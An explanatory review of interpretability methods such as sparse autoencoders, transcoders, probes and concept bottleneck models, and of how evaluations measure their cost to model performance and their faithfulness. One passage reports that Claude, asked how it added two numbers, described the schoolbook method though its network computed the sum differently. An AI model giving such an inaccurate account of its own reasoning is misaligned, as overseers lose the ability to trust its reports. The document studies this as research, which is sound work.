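# What interpretability methods cost and where they fail: findings from evaluations

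## What explanation methods do and how their costs and errors are measured

Interpretability methods, also called explanation methods, aim to show people why a machine-learning model gave a particular output. Developers use them to find faults in models and to watch for misuse, and doctors, lenders and courts may want an explanation before relying on a prediction. Evaluations have found that some methods make the model perform worse, and that many give explanations that are wrong, change from one run to the next, or help no more than a simpler tool would.

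Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes a case that shows why people want explanations. A model for predicting deaths from pneumonia gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that had lowered these patients' risk. Someone could find this fault by examining what the model had learned about asthma, but not by measuring its accuracy on past records.

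### Models, activations and loss

A model is a mathematical function that turns an input into an output using adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts these numbers over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Most modern models are neural networks, which compute in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and computes a new list, called its activation, which it passes to the next layer. A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, takes in text as a series of tokens (words or fragments of words) and outputs a probability for every token that could come next.

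The loss measures how badly a model does, and training lowers it. For language models the standard measure is cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability p to the token that actually came next, the loss on that token is −ln p, measured in nats, and the model's loss is the average over a long text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats, one quarter gives 1.39, and one gives zero. Because the scale is logarithmic, small differences matter. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 nats means that the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token falls from 13.5% to 12.2%. For models that sort inputs into classes, evaluators more often report accuracy, the share of correct answers.

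### The main families of method

Attribution methods score each part of an input by how much it contributed to the output. If a network labels a photograph "dog", a saliency map shades each pixel by how strongly the "dog" score would respond to a slight change in that pixel. LIME fits a simple linear model that imitates the network near one input, and SHAP uses a formula from game theory to divide the output among the input's parts. These scores indicate which parts of the input matter, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that they don't show how the network processes those parts to reach an answer.

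A probe is a simple classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. The simplest version multiplies each number in an activation by a learned weight, adds up the results, averages these sums over the tokens of the prompt and flags the prompt if the average passes a threshold. A successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but later layers may never use it.

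Individual neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that addresses this by approximating an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Its training minimises ‖a − â‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where a is the activation, â is the reconstruction, f lists the strengths of the features and λ sets the penalty for using many features. Researchers then name each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

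A transcoder resembles an SAE but predicts the output of a model component from its input, so it can stand in for that component. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) built one with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku. On a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated features for California, the output changed to "Sacramento". They chose this example because the method worked on it, and they estimated that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

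Other methods give explanations in words. The easiest is to ask a language model to explain its own answer. A more elaborate one is the natural language autoencoder, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One copy of a language model turns an activation into a text, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone, and training favours texts that allow a close reconstruction. In an example from Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet, and the autoencoder's text included "rabbit" as the planned last word before the rhyme appeared in the output.

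All of these methods are post hoc, meaning that they explain a model that has already been trained. The alternative is a model interpretable by design, which developers train under constraints that make it easier to understand. A concept bottleneck model, for example, must first predict concepts that people have named and then base its answer on them. For a knee X-ray, it might score bone spurs and narrowing of the joint before it grades the arthritis, and a doctor who sees a wrong score can correct it and get a new grade. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, cite work on knee X-rays in which such corrections improved the results, but they add that concepts curated by experts do not transfer easily to other tasks. Other designs restrict the network's structure, for instance by forcing most of its connections to zero, and let it form its own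 concepts. Models built in any of these ways can still be hard to understand if they are large. Lipton notes that a deep enough decision tree may be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

### When a method can lower performance

*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language models, lists as an advantage of post hoc methods that they are guaranteed not to affect performance. This is true of a saliency map, which is computed from the finished network without changing any parameters. The guarantee no longer holds once the explanation is used inside the model.

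Replacing components of a network with transcoders, which approximate them, produces a replacement model that has the approximation's errors. A common measure of the damage is loss recovered. Deleting an activation increases the model's loss, and loss recovered is the share of that increase that using the activation's reconstruction eliminates. Steering, which alters activations while the model runs to change its behaviour, can disturb abilities it was not meant to affect. Constraining a model during training rules out some of the solutions that an ordinary model could have used to reach a lower loss.

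Explanations also take time and money to compute, and the amounts vary widely between methods. A model that must wait for an explanation is slower, even if its answers are just as good. A probe adds almost nothing because the model has already computed the activations it reads, whereas Kramár and colleagues estimate that monitoring every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost. A natural language autoencoder generates hundreds of tokens for each activation it reads, which Anthropic says makes it impractical to run on every token of a long transcript.

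Researchers disagree about whether models designed to be interpretable must be less accurate. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) describes the trade-off as a common belief that need not hold in practice. It offers another reason for the popularity of post hoc methods: companies prefer off-the-shelf, general-purpose models and think about interpretability later, so researchers who design interpretable models are always catching up. If that is right, an accuracy gap between an interpretable model and the best available black box partly reflects how much effort went into each. A fair comparison would give both the same training data and computing budget. Lipton also raises the question of when a real loss of accuracy is worth accepting. A hospital might win doctors' trust with a more transparent model but treat patients less well because the model's predictions are worse.

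### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can be easy to produce and still be false. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two properties that researchers had often conflated: faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects how the model reached its output, and plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people.

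Claude, for example, can add 36 and 59 and output 95 without writing out any steps. If a user then asks how it got the answer, it describes the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the network instead used two parallel paths, one that approximated the sum and one that worked out its last digit, and combined them to produce 95. The schoolbook description is correct arithmetic and most readers would accept it, but it does not match what the network computed.

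The evidence against that description comes from another explanation method, Anthropic's own tracing technique, which captures only a fraction of the model's computation. Evaluators often have to check one explanation against another imperfect one, because nobody has a record of the model's true reasoning. The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* therefore treats every measure of faithfulness as a proxy with its own assumptions. Conclusions can differ between tasks and models, and validating faithfulness remains an open problem.

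Jacovi and Goldberg argue against judging an explanation's faithfulness by asking people whether it looks right, because anyone who could tell would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They also warn against inferring faithfulness from usefulness. In their hypothetical example, a heat-map highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users learn to rely on answers with sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with how the model decided. A plausible but unfaithful explanation could be the worst outcome in a courtroom, where a judge might take such highlights as the real grounds for predicting that a defendant will reoffend.

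They hold models that are interpretable by design to the same standard, since "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify. But they do not expect any method to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies the model and so will differ from it on some inputs. It is more useful to ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, than whether it is faithful at all.

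### The questions an evaluator asks

To measure a method's cost, evaluators run the model with and without the method on the same data and compare loss, accuracy and running time. This requires no theory of what a true explanation would be.

Evaluators next check whether the explanation depends on the trained model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects findings that attribution, probes, SAEs and even intervention-based methods can yield plausible-looking explanations of networks with random weights. Evaluators therefore use null baselines, which are versions of a method with the learned part made random. A meaningful explanation should clearly beat these baselines. An explanation can do so and still point to the wrong part of the model, so evaluators also test whether the model uses the identified part, typically by changing that part and watching the output.

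Another measure is stability, meaning whether a second run, with different random settings or a reworded input, gives the same explanation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes some disagreements to ordinary sampling error and others to the possibility that several incompatible explanations fit one network equally well. More data of the same kind would not settle the latter disagreements. Practical value is a separate measure, because a faithful and stable explanation may still do no better than a simpler tool, or may not help readers predict or correct the model.

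Results on one question do not carry over to another. Barez and colleagues want a method to do well on every dimension of their evaluation framework, including stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. They complain that papers often report selected examples and omit comparisons with simple baselines.

The test a claim needs depends on its wording. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. A probe that predicts refusal from a layer's activations is evidence that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If altering those activations changes how often the model refuses, that is evidence about the effect of the alteration on the prompts tested. Neither result shows that the researchers have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that their intervention will work against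 new attacks. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary, in which a verb like "encodes" can suggest cause, than to unreliable findings.

The table below pairs common claims with tests that could refute them.

| Claim | Test | Result that counts against the claim |
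|---|---|---|
| The model works as well with the explanation built in, or after steering | Run the original and the altered model on the same tasks | Higher loss, lower accuracy or damage to unrelated abilities |
| A model interpretable by design is as accurate as an ordinary one | Train both with equal data and computing budgets | The ordinary model does better |
| The method is cheap to run | Measure time and computation per output | The overhead is too large for the intended use |
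| The explanation reflects what the model learned | Apply the same method to a network with random weights | The random network yields an equally good explanation |
| The activations contain a given property | Train the same probe on random labels | Accuracy is about as high |
| The model needs this component or property | Delete it | The behaviour persists |
| These components are enough to produce the behaviour | Replace the activity of all the others with reference values | The behaviour disappears |
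| This is the only mechanism | Search for a different set of components that works as well | The search finds one |
| The finding is stable | Repeat with new random seeds, settings and paraphrases | The explanations disagree |
| A description in words is true | Check its statements against known facts, such as the input text | Some statements are false |
| The method is worth its complexity | Give a simpler tool the same task and data | The simpler tool does as well |
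| The explanation helps people | Have people predict or correct the model with and without it | They do no better with it |

The deletion test can mislead in two ways. Barez and colleagues note that a network may hold redundant copies of the same information, or compensate through another path, so an unchanged output does not prove that the model did not use the deleted part. Deletion can also damage neighbouring information, which changes the output for reasons that have little to do with the property being tested.

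## Running a model on its own explanation: how much performance is lost

The features an SAE finds in an activation add up to only an approximation of it. To measure what is missing, researchers replace the activation with that sum and test how well the model still predicts text. They can run the same test with a transcoder.

### The substitution test

Modern language models are mostly transformers, in which each layer adds its results to a running total called the residual stream. A layer contains an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's activation separately. Evaluators can insert an SAE into the residual stream or at the output of either component. They then proceed as follows:

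1. They run the original model on text that played no part in training the SAE, and record the average loss.
2. They run the model on the same text again, but at the chosen layer they pass each activation a through the SAE, which returns a reconstruction â.
3. They put â in the place of a for every token and let the remaining layers finish.
4. They record the new loss and subtract the old one.

The SAE computes the reconstruction in two steps:

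f = σ(W₁a + b₁)

â = W₂f + b₂

Training determines the matrices W₁ and W₂ and the lists of numbers b₁ and b₂. Each entry of f is the strength of one feature, and each column of W₂ is a feature's direction. The function σ sets most of the strengths to zero.

Developers have several ways to keep the number of active features small. The penalty λ‖f‖₁ in the training formula given earlier increases with the features' total strength, but it also pulls the strength of every active feature towards zero. To avoid this side effect, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, used a function called TopK, which keeps the k strongest features and discards the rest, so that training only has to minimise the reconstruction error ‖a − â‖². Another function, JumpReLU, gives each feature its own threshold and lets the number of active features vary from token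 to token. With all these methods, having fewer active features makes the explanation easier to read but usually reduces the model's performance more.

A small rise in loss does not show that the features are meaningful. Gao and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited features and only one active at a time could reconstruct perfectly by assigning a separate feature to every possible activation, without revealing any structure.

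### Measures of the damage

Many papers report explained variance, which evaluators can calculate without running the rest of the model:

explained variance = 1 − E‖a − â‖² / E‖a − ā‖²

Here ā is the average activation and E denotes an average over many tokens. Perfect reconstruction scores 100%, and always guessing ā scores 0%.

The measure gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most, which need not be the ones that matter to the output. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found an extreme case. In many models a few very large values cause most of the variance, up to 99.9% of it, to lie along a single direction. An SAE that reproduces this direction gets a high score however badly it does on the others. If the direction holds a share w of the variance and the SAE gets it almost exactly right, then

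unexplained variance overall ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained variance in all other directions.

For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. To fix this, they removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. With the same number of active features, inserting the new SAE did up to 44% less damage to the model.

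*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a set of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen3 models, also found that explained variance did not always track model performance. Doubling the number of active features from 80 to 160 hardly changed the explained variance but generally reduced the increase in the model's loss. That increase also depended on where in the model the SAE was placed, so a good result at one layer is weak evidence about the others. In Qwen3-1.7B, SAEs on the residual stream and the MLP outputs preserved most of the performance in the first two layers, much less in the next few, and progressively more after that. SAEs on attention outputs did worse.

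Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the altered model's predictions have moved from the original's. If the original gives token t the probability P(t) and the altered model gives it Q(t), the divergence is

KL = Σ P(t) ln(P(t)/Q(t)),

summed over every token in the vocabulary. Suppose the original gives three words probabilities of 50%, 40% and 10%, and the altered model gives them 50%, 10% and 40%. If the first word comes next, the loss on that token is unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.42 nats. KL divergence is thus the better measure of whether the altered model behaves like the original, and the rise in loss is the better measure of whether it has become worse at its task.

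*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the usual formula for loss recovered, in which deleting an activation means setting every number in it to zero:

loss recovered = (L_deleted − L_reconstructed) / (L_deleted − L_original)

Suppose the original model has a loss of 2.00 nats, the reconstruction raises it to 2.18, and deletion raises it to 12.00. The loss recovered is then (12.00 − 2.18) / (12.00 − 2.00), or 98.2%.

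That sounds close to perfect mainly because deletion does so much damage. A model that guessed uniformly among 50,000 tokens would have a loss of only 10.8 nats, so deletion here leaves the model worse than blind guessing. A reconstruction that raised the loss to 3.00 would still score 90%, even though the typical probability of the correct token would have fallen from 13.5% to 5%. Scores from different layers or models are also hard to compare, because deletion does more damage in some than in others.

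### Expressing the loss as training compute

Gao and colleagues proposed a different yardstick: how much computation a developer would need to train an ordinary model with the same loss. As developers spend more computation C on training, loss tends to fall along a smooth curve. The simplest version is L = K·C^(−α), where K and α are constants fitted to models of different sizes. On that curve,

equivalent share of compute = (L_reconstructed / L_original)^(−1/α).

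With α = 0.05, the losses in the illustration give (2.18/2.00)^(−20), or about 18%. Although the SAE recovers 98.2% of the loss, the model running with it is no better than one trained on about 18% of the budget.

The answer is sensitive to the curve. Some of the loss on real text is irreducible, since even a perfect model could not always know the next word. Adding an irreducible loss L₀ gives L = L₀ + K·C^(−α), and the formula becomes

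equivalent share of compute = ((L_reconstructed − L₀) / (L_original − L₀))^(−1/α).

The table applies it to the same rise from 2.00 to 2.18 nats.

| Irreducible loss L₀ (nats) | Exponent α | Equivalent share of compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 18% |
| 1.00 | 0.05 | 4% |
| 1.00 | 0.10 | 19% |
| 1.50 | 0.20 | 21% |

Adding an irreducible loss of 1.00 while keeping the old exponent cuts the answer from 18% to 4%. But a developer who adds this term has to refit the exponent, which will usually be larger. The rows with answers near 20% all describe curves that are equally steep at a loss of 2.00. For a small rise in loss, the answer depends on this local steepness, so an evaluator who expresses the rise as an equivalent amount of compute should also report the fitted curve.

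The best-known figure of this kind, now mainly of historical interest, comes from 2024, when Gao and colleagues inserted an SAE with 16 million features into OpenAI's GPT-4, five sixths of the way through the network. The SAE recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. On the simple curve with α = 0.05, a tenfold cut in compute raises the loss by about 12%, so the result does not mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities.

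Larger SAEs would narrow the gap, but Gao and colleagues found reasons to doubt that they would close it. Within the GPT-4 family, bigger models needed bigger SAEs to reach the same reconstruction error. The error also fitted a curve that levels off above zero as features are added, perhaps because activations contain some unstructured noise. Allowing more features to be active at once lowered that level but made the explanation less readable.

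### Inserting several SAEs and fine-tuning the model around them

Tracing a computation through a network requires SAEs at several layers, and each SAE after the first receives activations that earlier reconstructions have distorted. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) reports a loss of 3.55 nats in Llama-3.1-8B with three SAEs inserted and 7.83 with seven. With five SAEs at a different set of layers, the loss was almost 10 nats, worse than ignoring the context and predicting each token from its overall frequency. The damage evidently depends on the SAEs' positions as well as their number.

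Chen and colleagues reduced the drop in performance by adjusting the model and leaving the SAEs unchanged. They used low-rank adaptation, a form of fine-tuning that takes little compute because it freezes each weight matrix and adds to it the product of two much smaller trainable matrices. The training minimized the KL divergence between the model's predictions with the SAE inserted and the original model's predictions. With a single SAE in models of the Gemma 2 family, 15 million tokens of this training closed 30 to 55% of the gap in loss. The gains were larger with several SAEs. The loss fell from 3.55 to 2.45 nats with three and from 7.83 to 2.78 with seven. Scores with an SAE inserted also improved on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and on two other benchmarks.

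An alternative called end-to-end training takes more compute and trains the SAE itself on the model's predictions. On Gemma-2-2B, this took 243 hours to reach a loss that an ordinary SAE with a fine-tuned model reached in 12. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss than fine-tuning did.

After fine-tuning, the explanation applies to the adapted model rather than the original. The later layers have been trained to compensate for the SAE's errors, so the adapted model may reach its answers differently. This matters little to a developer who plans to deploy the adapted model, but someone investigating a fault in the original would have to check that the adapted model has the same fault for the same reason.

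### Do SAE errors do more harm than random ones?

Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that replacing a GPT-2 activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions significantly more than moving the activation the same distance in a random direction. Judging the SAE's errors by their size, as if they were random noise, would therefore underestimate the harm they do. Gurnee called the errors pathological, and the result suggested that SAEs were systematically missing something important to the model's predictions.

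*Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) found that SAE errors look unusually harmful largely because they are compared with purely random errors. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Purely random errors don't follow this pattern, and the model is less sensitive to them. Lee and Heimersheim instead moved the activation along the difference between two other real activations, or between two artificial ones with matching statistics. These more realistic errors did roughly as much harm as SAE errors of the same size. The match was close at the middle layer they studied most but varied considerably between layers, so the choice of comparison may not explain the whole effect.

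SAE errors are systematic. *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels et al., 2025) shows that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and more than 90% of its length. Larger and smaller SAEs mostly have high error on the same passages. The average loss can therefore look acceptable even when an SAE reconstructs particular kinds of text badly, and a larger SAE may not reconstruct them any better.

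### Replacement models built from transcoders

An SAE describes the state of the network at one point. To describe a step of the computation, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. A transcoder imitates an MLP using a wider layer in which only a few features are active at a time. When transcoders replace all of a model's MLPs, researchers can follow one feature's effect on the next.

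Anthropic's circuit tracing, the technique behind the Dallas and Austin example above, uses a variant called a cross-layer transcoder. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and helps imitate the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) tested the largest version, with 10 million features, on a small 18-layer language model. The replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts.

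The replacement model disagreed with the original on half of the prompts, but how serious that is depends on how the prompts were chosen. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts that the original completed correctly with less than 80% confidence, in order to leave out easy predictions. Agreement would probably be higher on ordinary text, which includes many easy tokens. The selection also guarantees the original a perfect score, and even an equally good model trained separately would miss some of these prompts. Still, a replacement that disagrees on half of them cannot serve as a general substitute for the original.

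To explain a particular output, Ameisen and colleagues used a local replacement model. They ran the original model on one prompt, calculated the error in the transcoder's imitation of each MLP output, and added these errors back as fixed corrections. They also held the attention patterns constant. The local replacement model reproduces the original's output exactly no matter how poor the transcoder is, so the match is not evidence that the explanation is correct.

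The corrections appear in the resulting diagram as error nodes, which influence other nodes but are themselves unexplained. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a garbled request to write malware, the model refused. Almost every node on the garbled words was an error node, so the researchers could not trace what had activated the features for refusal.

Two scores indicate how much of the computation falls into error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to important nodes that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is stricter and counts only influence that runs from the prompt to the output entirely through features. Cross-layer transcoders scored 0.80 on completeness and 0.61 on replacement. Ordinary transcoders with the same total number of features scored 0.78 and 0.37.

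Ameisen and colleagues also altered activations in both the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean identical directions). The discrepancies grew over later layers, and were greatest in the sizes of the effects. A diagram is therefore less reliable when it shows a longer chain of steps.

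A cross-layer transcoder can also match the model's behaviour using steps the model doesn't use. *Cross-layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits* (Lange et al., 2026) describes a toy network built to compute logical functions in several known stages. The transcoder replaced these stages with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gave the same outputs. Common sparsity penalties can encourage such shortcuts, because skipping the intermediate stages requires fewer active features.

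One way to lower the cost is to explain less. The adapters that Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, developed model only what changes when developers fine-tune a base model to reason at length. Each original MLP from the base model stays in place, and a small transcoder beside it learns the difference between that MLP and its fine-tuned version. For a pair of 7-billion-parameter models, Hu and colleagues measured how often the most likely token differed from the fine-tuned model's choice:

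| Model compared with the fine-tuned model | Tokens on which the top choice differs |
|---|---|
| Base model | 39.2% |
| Fine-tuned model with the base model's MLPs | 28.5% |
| The same, plus adapters with 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% |
| The same, plus adapters with 10 active features per token | 9.2% |
| The same, with the MLPs retrained directly and no adapters | 8.5% |

The adapted models stayed coherent over thousands of tokens, so Hu and colleagues could run them on mathematics and science benchmarks. In a 32-billion-parameter pair, the adapted model was nearly as accurate as the fine-tuned one. The 7-billion-parameter version fell further short, but so did the model with directly retrained MLPs, which suggests that unsuitable training data caused most of the shortfall.

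These results are much better than a 50% match on difficult prompts, but the method explains less of the model. The base model's MLPs still perform most of the computation, and the adapters do not explain them. The method suits someone who wants to know what fine-tuning changed. In one case study, Hu and colleagues traced words of hesitation such as "wait" to about 2.5% of the adapter features. Removing these features more than halved response length without lowering accuracy on three of four benchmarks.

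### Why better reconstruction need not mean better replacement

Developers usually train transcoders to reproduce an MLP's output as closely as possible, assuming that a closer copy will be a better substitute, but a closer copy can be worse. For example, an MLP might output two numbers, one that accounts for 99% of the variance but has no effect on later layers, and another that accounts for 1% but determines the model's answer. A transcoder that copied only the first number would ruin the model's performance despite explaining 99% of the variance, while one that copied only the second would do no harm.

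Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found a milder version of this in real models. They compared transcoders with the MLP's own neurons, a much simpler alternative. For each token, they kept only the few dozen most strongly activated neurons and set the rest to zero, treating a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate features.

Ameisen and colleagues reported that neurons treated in this way did worse than transcoders at both reconstruction and replacement. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result on Gemma 3 4B until they added a learned linear map to correct the pruned MLP's output. With this correction, the neurons gave a lower KL divergence from the original model than transcoders did, although they still reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately. Further correction terms improved the reconstruction but not the KL divergence.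 The pattern held across models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders learn improves reconstruction but is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. However, the linear map was trained directly for low KL divergence, which may explain part of the neurons' advantage.

They then examined what transcoders had learned and found that many of the features were copies of neurons. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if the directions it reads from and writes to both closely matched those of a single neuron. In 13 publicly available transcoders, neuron features were usually a minority of the dictionary but were active far more often than other features. Two thirds of the way through the Gemma 3 models, neuron features accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activations. They were much rarer in the early layers of most models.

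Neuron features also accounted for most of the match between the transcoder and the MLP's local behaviour. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the two components' Jacobians, which are tables of how much each output number changes when each input number changes slightly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, one transcoder for Gemma 3 4B scored about 0.3. Its neuron features alone scored the same, and all its other features together scored about 0.05. In a test on addition in Llama 3.1 8B, removing the contributions of the relevant neuron features cut accuracy from 94.3% to 30.6%.

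To test which features were not just accidents of training, they trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. A feature counted as recurring if the other transcoder contained a close match. In TopK transcoders with 32,000 features, about 9,800 recurred, and 7,600 of these were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred, about half of them neuron features. The MLP has 20,480 neurons when positive and negative activations are counted separately, so even the million-feature transcoders found few stable features beyond the neurons. Many of the other features stayed close to their random starting directions.

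JumpReLU transcoders gave a different result. With 262,000 features, about 67,000 recurred and only 13,000 were neuron features, so more than 50,000 stable features match no single neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski do not explain these features. Their claim that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP is therefore better supported for TopK transcoders than for transcoders in general.

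The neurons also had disadvantages. At their strongest activations they were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, but over their full range they responded to a wider mixture of things. They did at least as well as transcoders at detecting 113 broad properties of text, but individual neurons did not pick out specific phrases. For each of 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", Shabalin and Piotrowski selected the best single feature or neuron and looked at the text that activated it most. In Gemma 3 4B, this text contained the pair 75.6% of the time for transcoder features and almost never for neurons. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope transcoders also achieved higher replacement scores than neurons in the kind of diagram that circuit tracing produces.

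Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend that comparisons between neurons and dictionary methods keep about 64 neurons per token and treat positive and negative activations separately. They also advise evaluators to look more closely at features that recur across training runs and match the original component's computation. Their evidence comes mostly from base models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They looked only briefly at cross-layer transcoders and at mixture-of-experts models, which activate different parts of the network for different tokens and make up most of the leading open models. The Jacobian describes only the effect of very small changes to the input, so a poor Jacobian match does not prove that a feature would mislead someone who makes a large intervention.

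### When the inputs are unfamiliar

All of these measurements depend on the text used for the test. A simplified model can agree with the original on familiar data but differ from it on other data. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) showed this with small transformers trained to match brackets. The training sequences used 20 types of bracket nested up to ten deep. The networks learned to close brackets almost perfectly, even in arrangements that were not in the training data.

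Friedman and colleagues then simplified the part of the network that decides which earlier bracket to attend to. One method reduced its 32-dimensional internal representations to as few as four dimensions. The simplified network made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. It often failed on new arrangements where the original succeeded, so a researcher who studied only the simplified version would have underestimated what the network could do.

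Another simplification produced the opposite error. It forced the network to attend to a single earlier bracket instead of spreading its attention. The simplified network was faithful to the original on new arrangements, but did slightly better on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. A researcher studying the simplified network would therefore have missed some of the original's failures.

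Similar gaps appeared in larger transformers that Friedman and colleagues trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The gaps were wider for predictions that require a precise rule, such as which bracket to close, than for predictions that many nearby clues support. These experiments used simpler techniques than SAEs or transcoders, but in Ameisen and colleagues' work, error nodes dominated almost completely on a garbled malware request, which was also far from ordinary text. An evaluator who wants to use a replacement model to study attacks or rare failures should measure its loss on examples of them, because a good average on web text is weak evidence of how it performs in those cases.

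## Concept bottlenecks and simple models: is accuracy lost?

Developers can avoid the approximation errors of a replacement model by training a model that is interpretable by design, but the constraints that make it readable may also make it less accurate. Measuring any loss of accuracy requires comparing two separately trained models.

### What makes a comparison fair

Comparisons with concept bottlenecks can easily break the requirement that both models learn from the same data, because annotators have labelled the bottleneck model's training examples with concepts as well as answers. An ordinary model trained without the concept labels has less to learn from, so outperforming it does not prove that the bottleneck loses no accuracy.

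Both models should also get the same tuning effort. A researcher who tries fifty settings for a new interpretable model and one for the reference model will underestimate how much accuracy is lost. The reference should be the best unconstrained model that anyone could train on the data, which for a spreadsheet may be a set of decision trees rather than a neural network. Retraining the interpretable model without its constraint isolates the effect of the constraint, but the resulting model may be a weak reference.

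Finally, researchers should train each model several times with different random seeds and report the spread. The choice of test examples adds further uncertainty. With 5,800 test images and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error from this source is about half a percentage point.

### Rudin's argument and the replies

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, makes the best-known case that interpretable models need not be less accurate. Her claim is strongest for tabular data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past arrests. She argued that simple models are usually nearly as accurate as the most complex ones on such data. In one of her examples, a short list of rules predicts rearrest from age, sex and prior offences about as accurately as COMPAS, a proprietary risk score used in US courts.

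Rudin reasoned that many different models often fit a dataset almost equally well, and that a large set of good models probably includes a simple one. A readable model also helps analysts find errors in the data between rounds of analysis, and fixing those errors may improve accuracy more than switching to a flexible model would.

Additive models provide some of the best evidence for her view. They compute a score as

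score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ),

where each f is a curve that a person can plot and inspect. Their usual rivals, boosted trees, add up hundreds of small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the ones before it. Because each tree can combine several features, nobody can plot the whole model this way.

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, compared simple and complex models at predicting deaths from pneumonia, using data in which asthma appeared to lower a patient's risk. They measured the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. An additive model with some terms for pairs of features scored 0.858, boosted trees 0.849 and plain logistic regression 0.843. On a second task, predicting readmission to hospital, the additive model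 and the boosted trees both scored 0.78. In the additive model, the misleading asthma effect was a single term that an analyst could see and delete.

This evidence comes from problems where people had already chosen meaningful data columns. An image has only pixels, and a separate curve for each pixel would predict poorly and explain little. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) trace the belief in a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability partly to image recognition, where neural networks trained to predict the answer directly overtook early models based on concepts.

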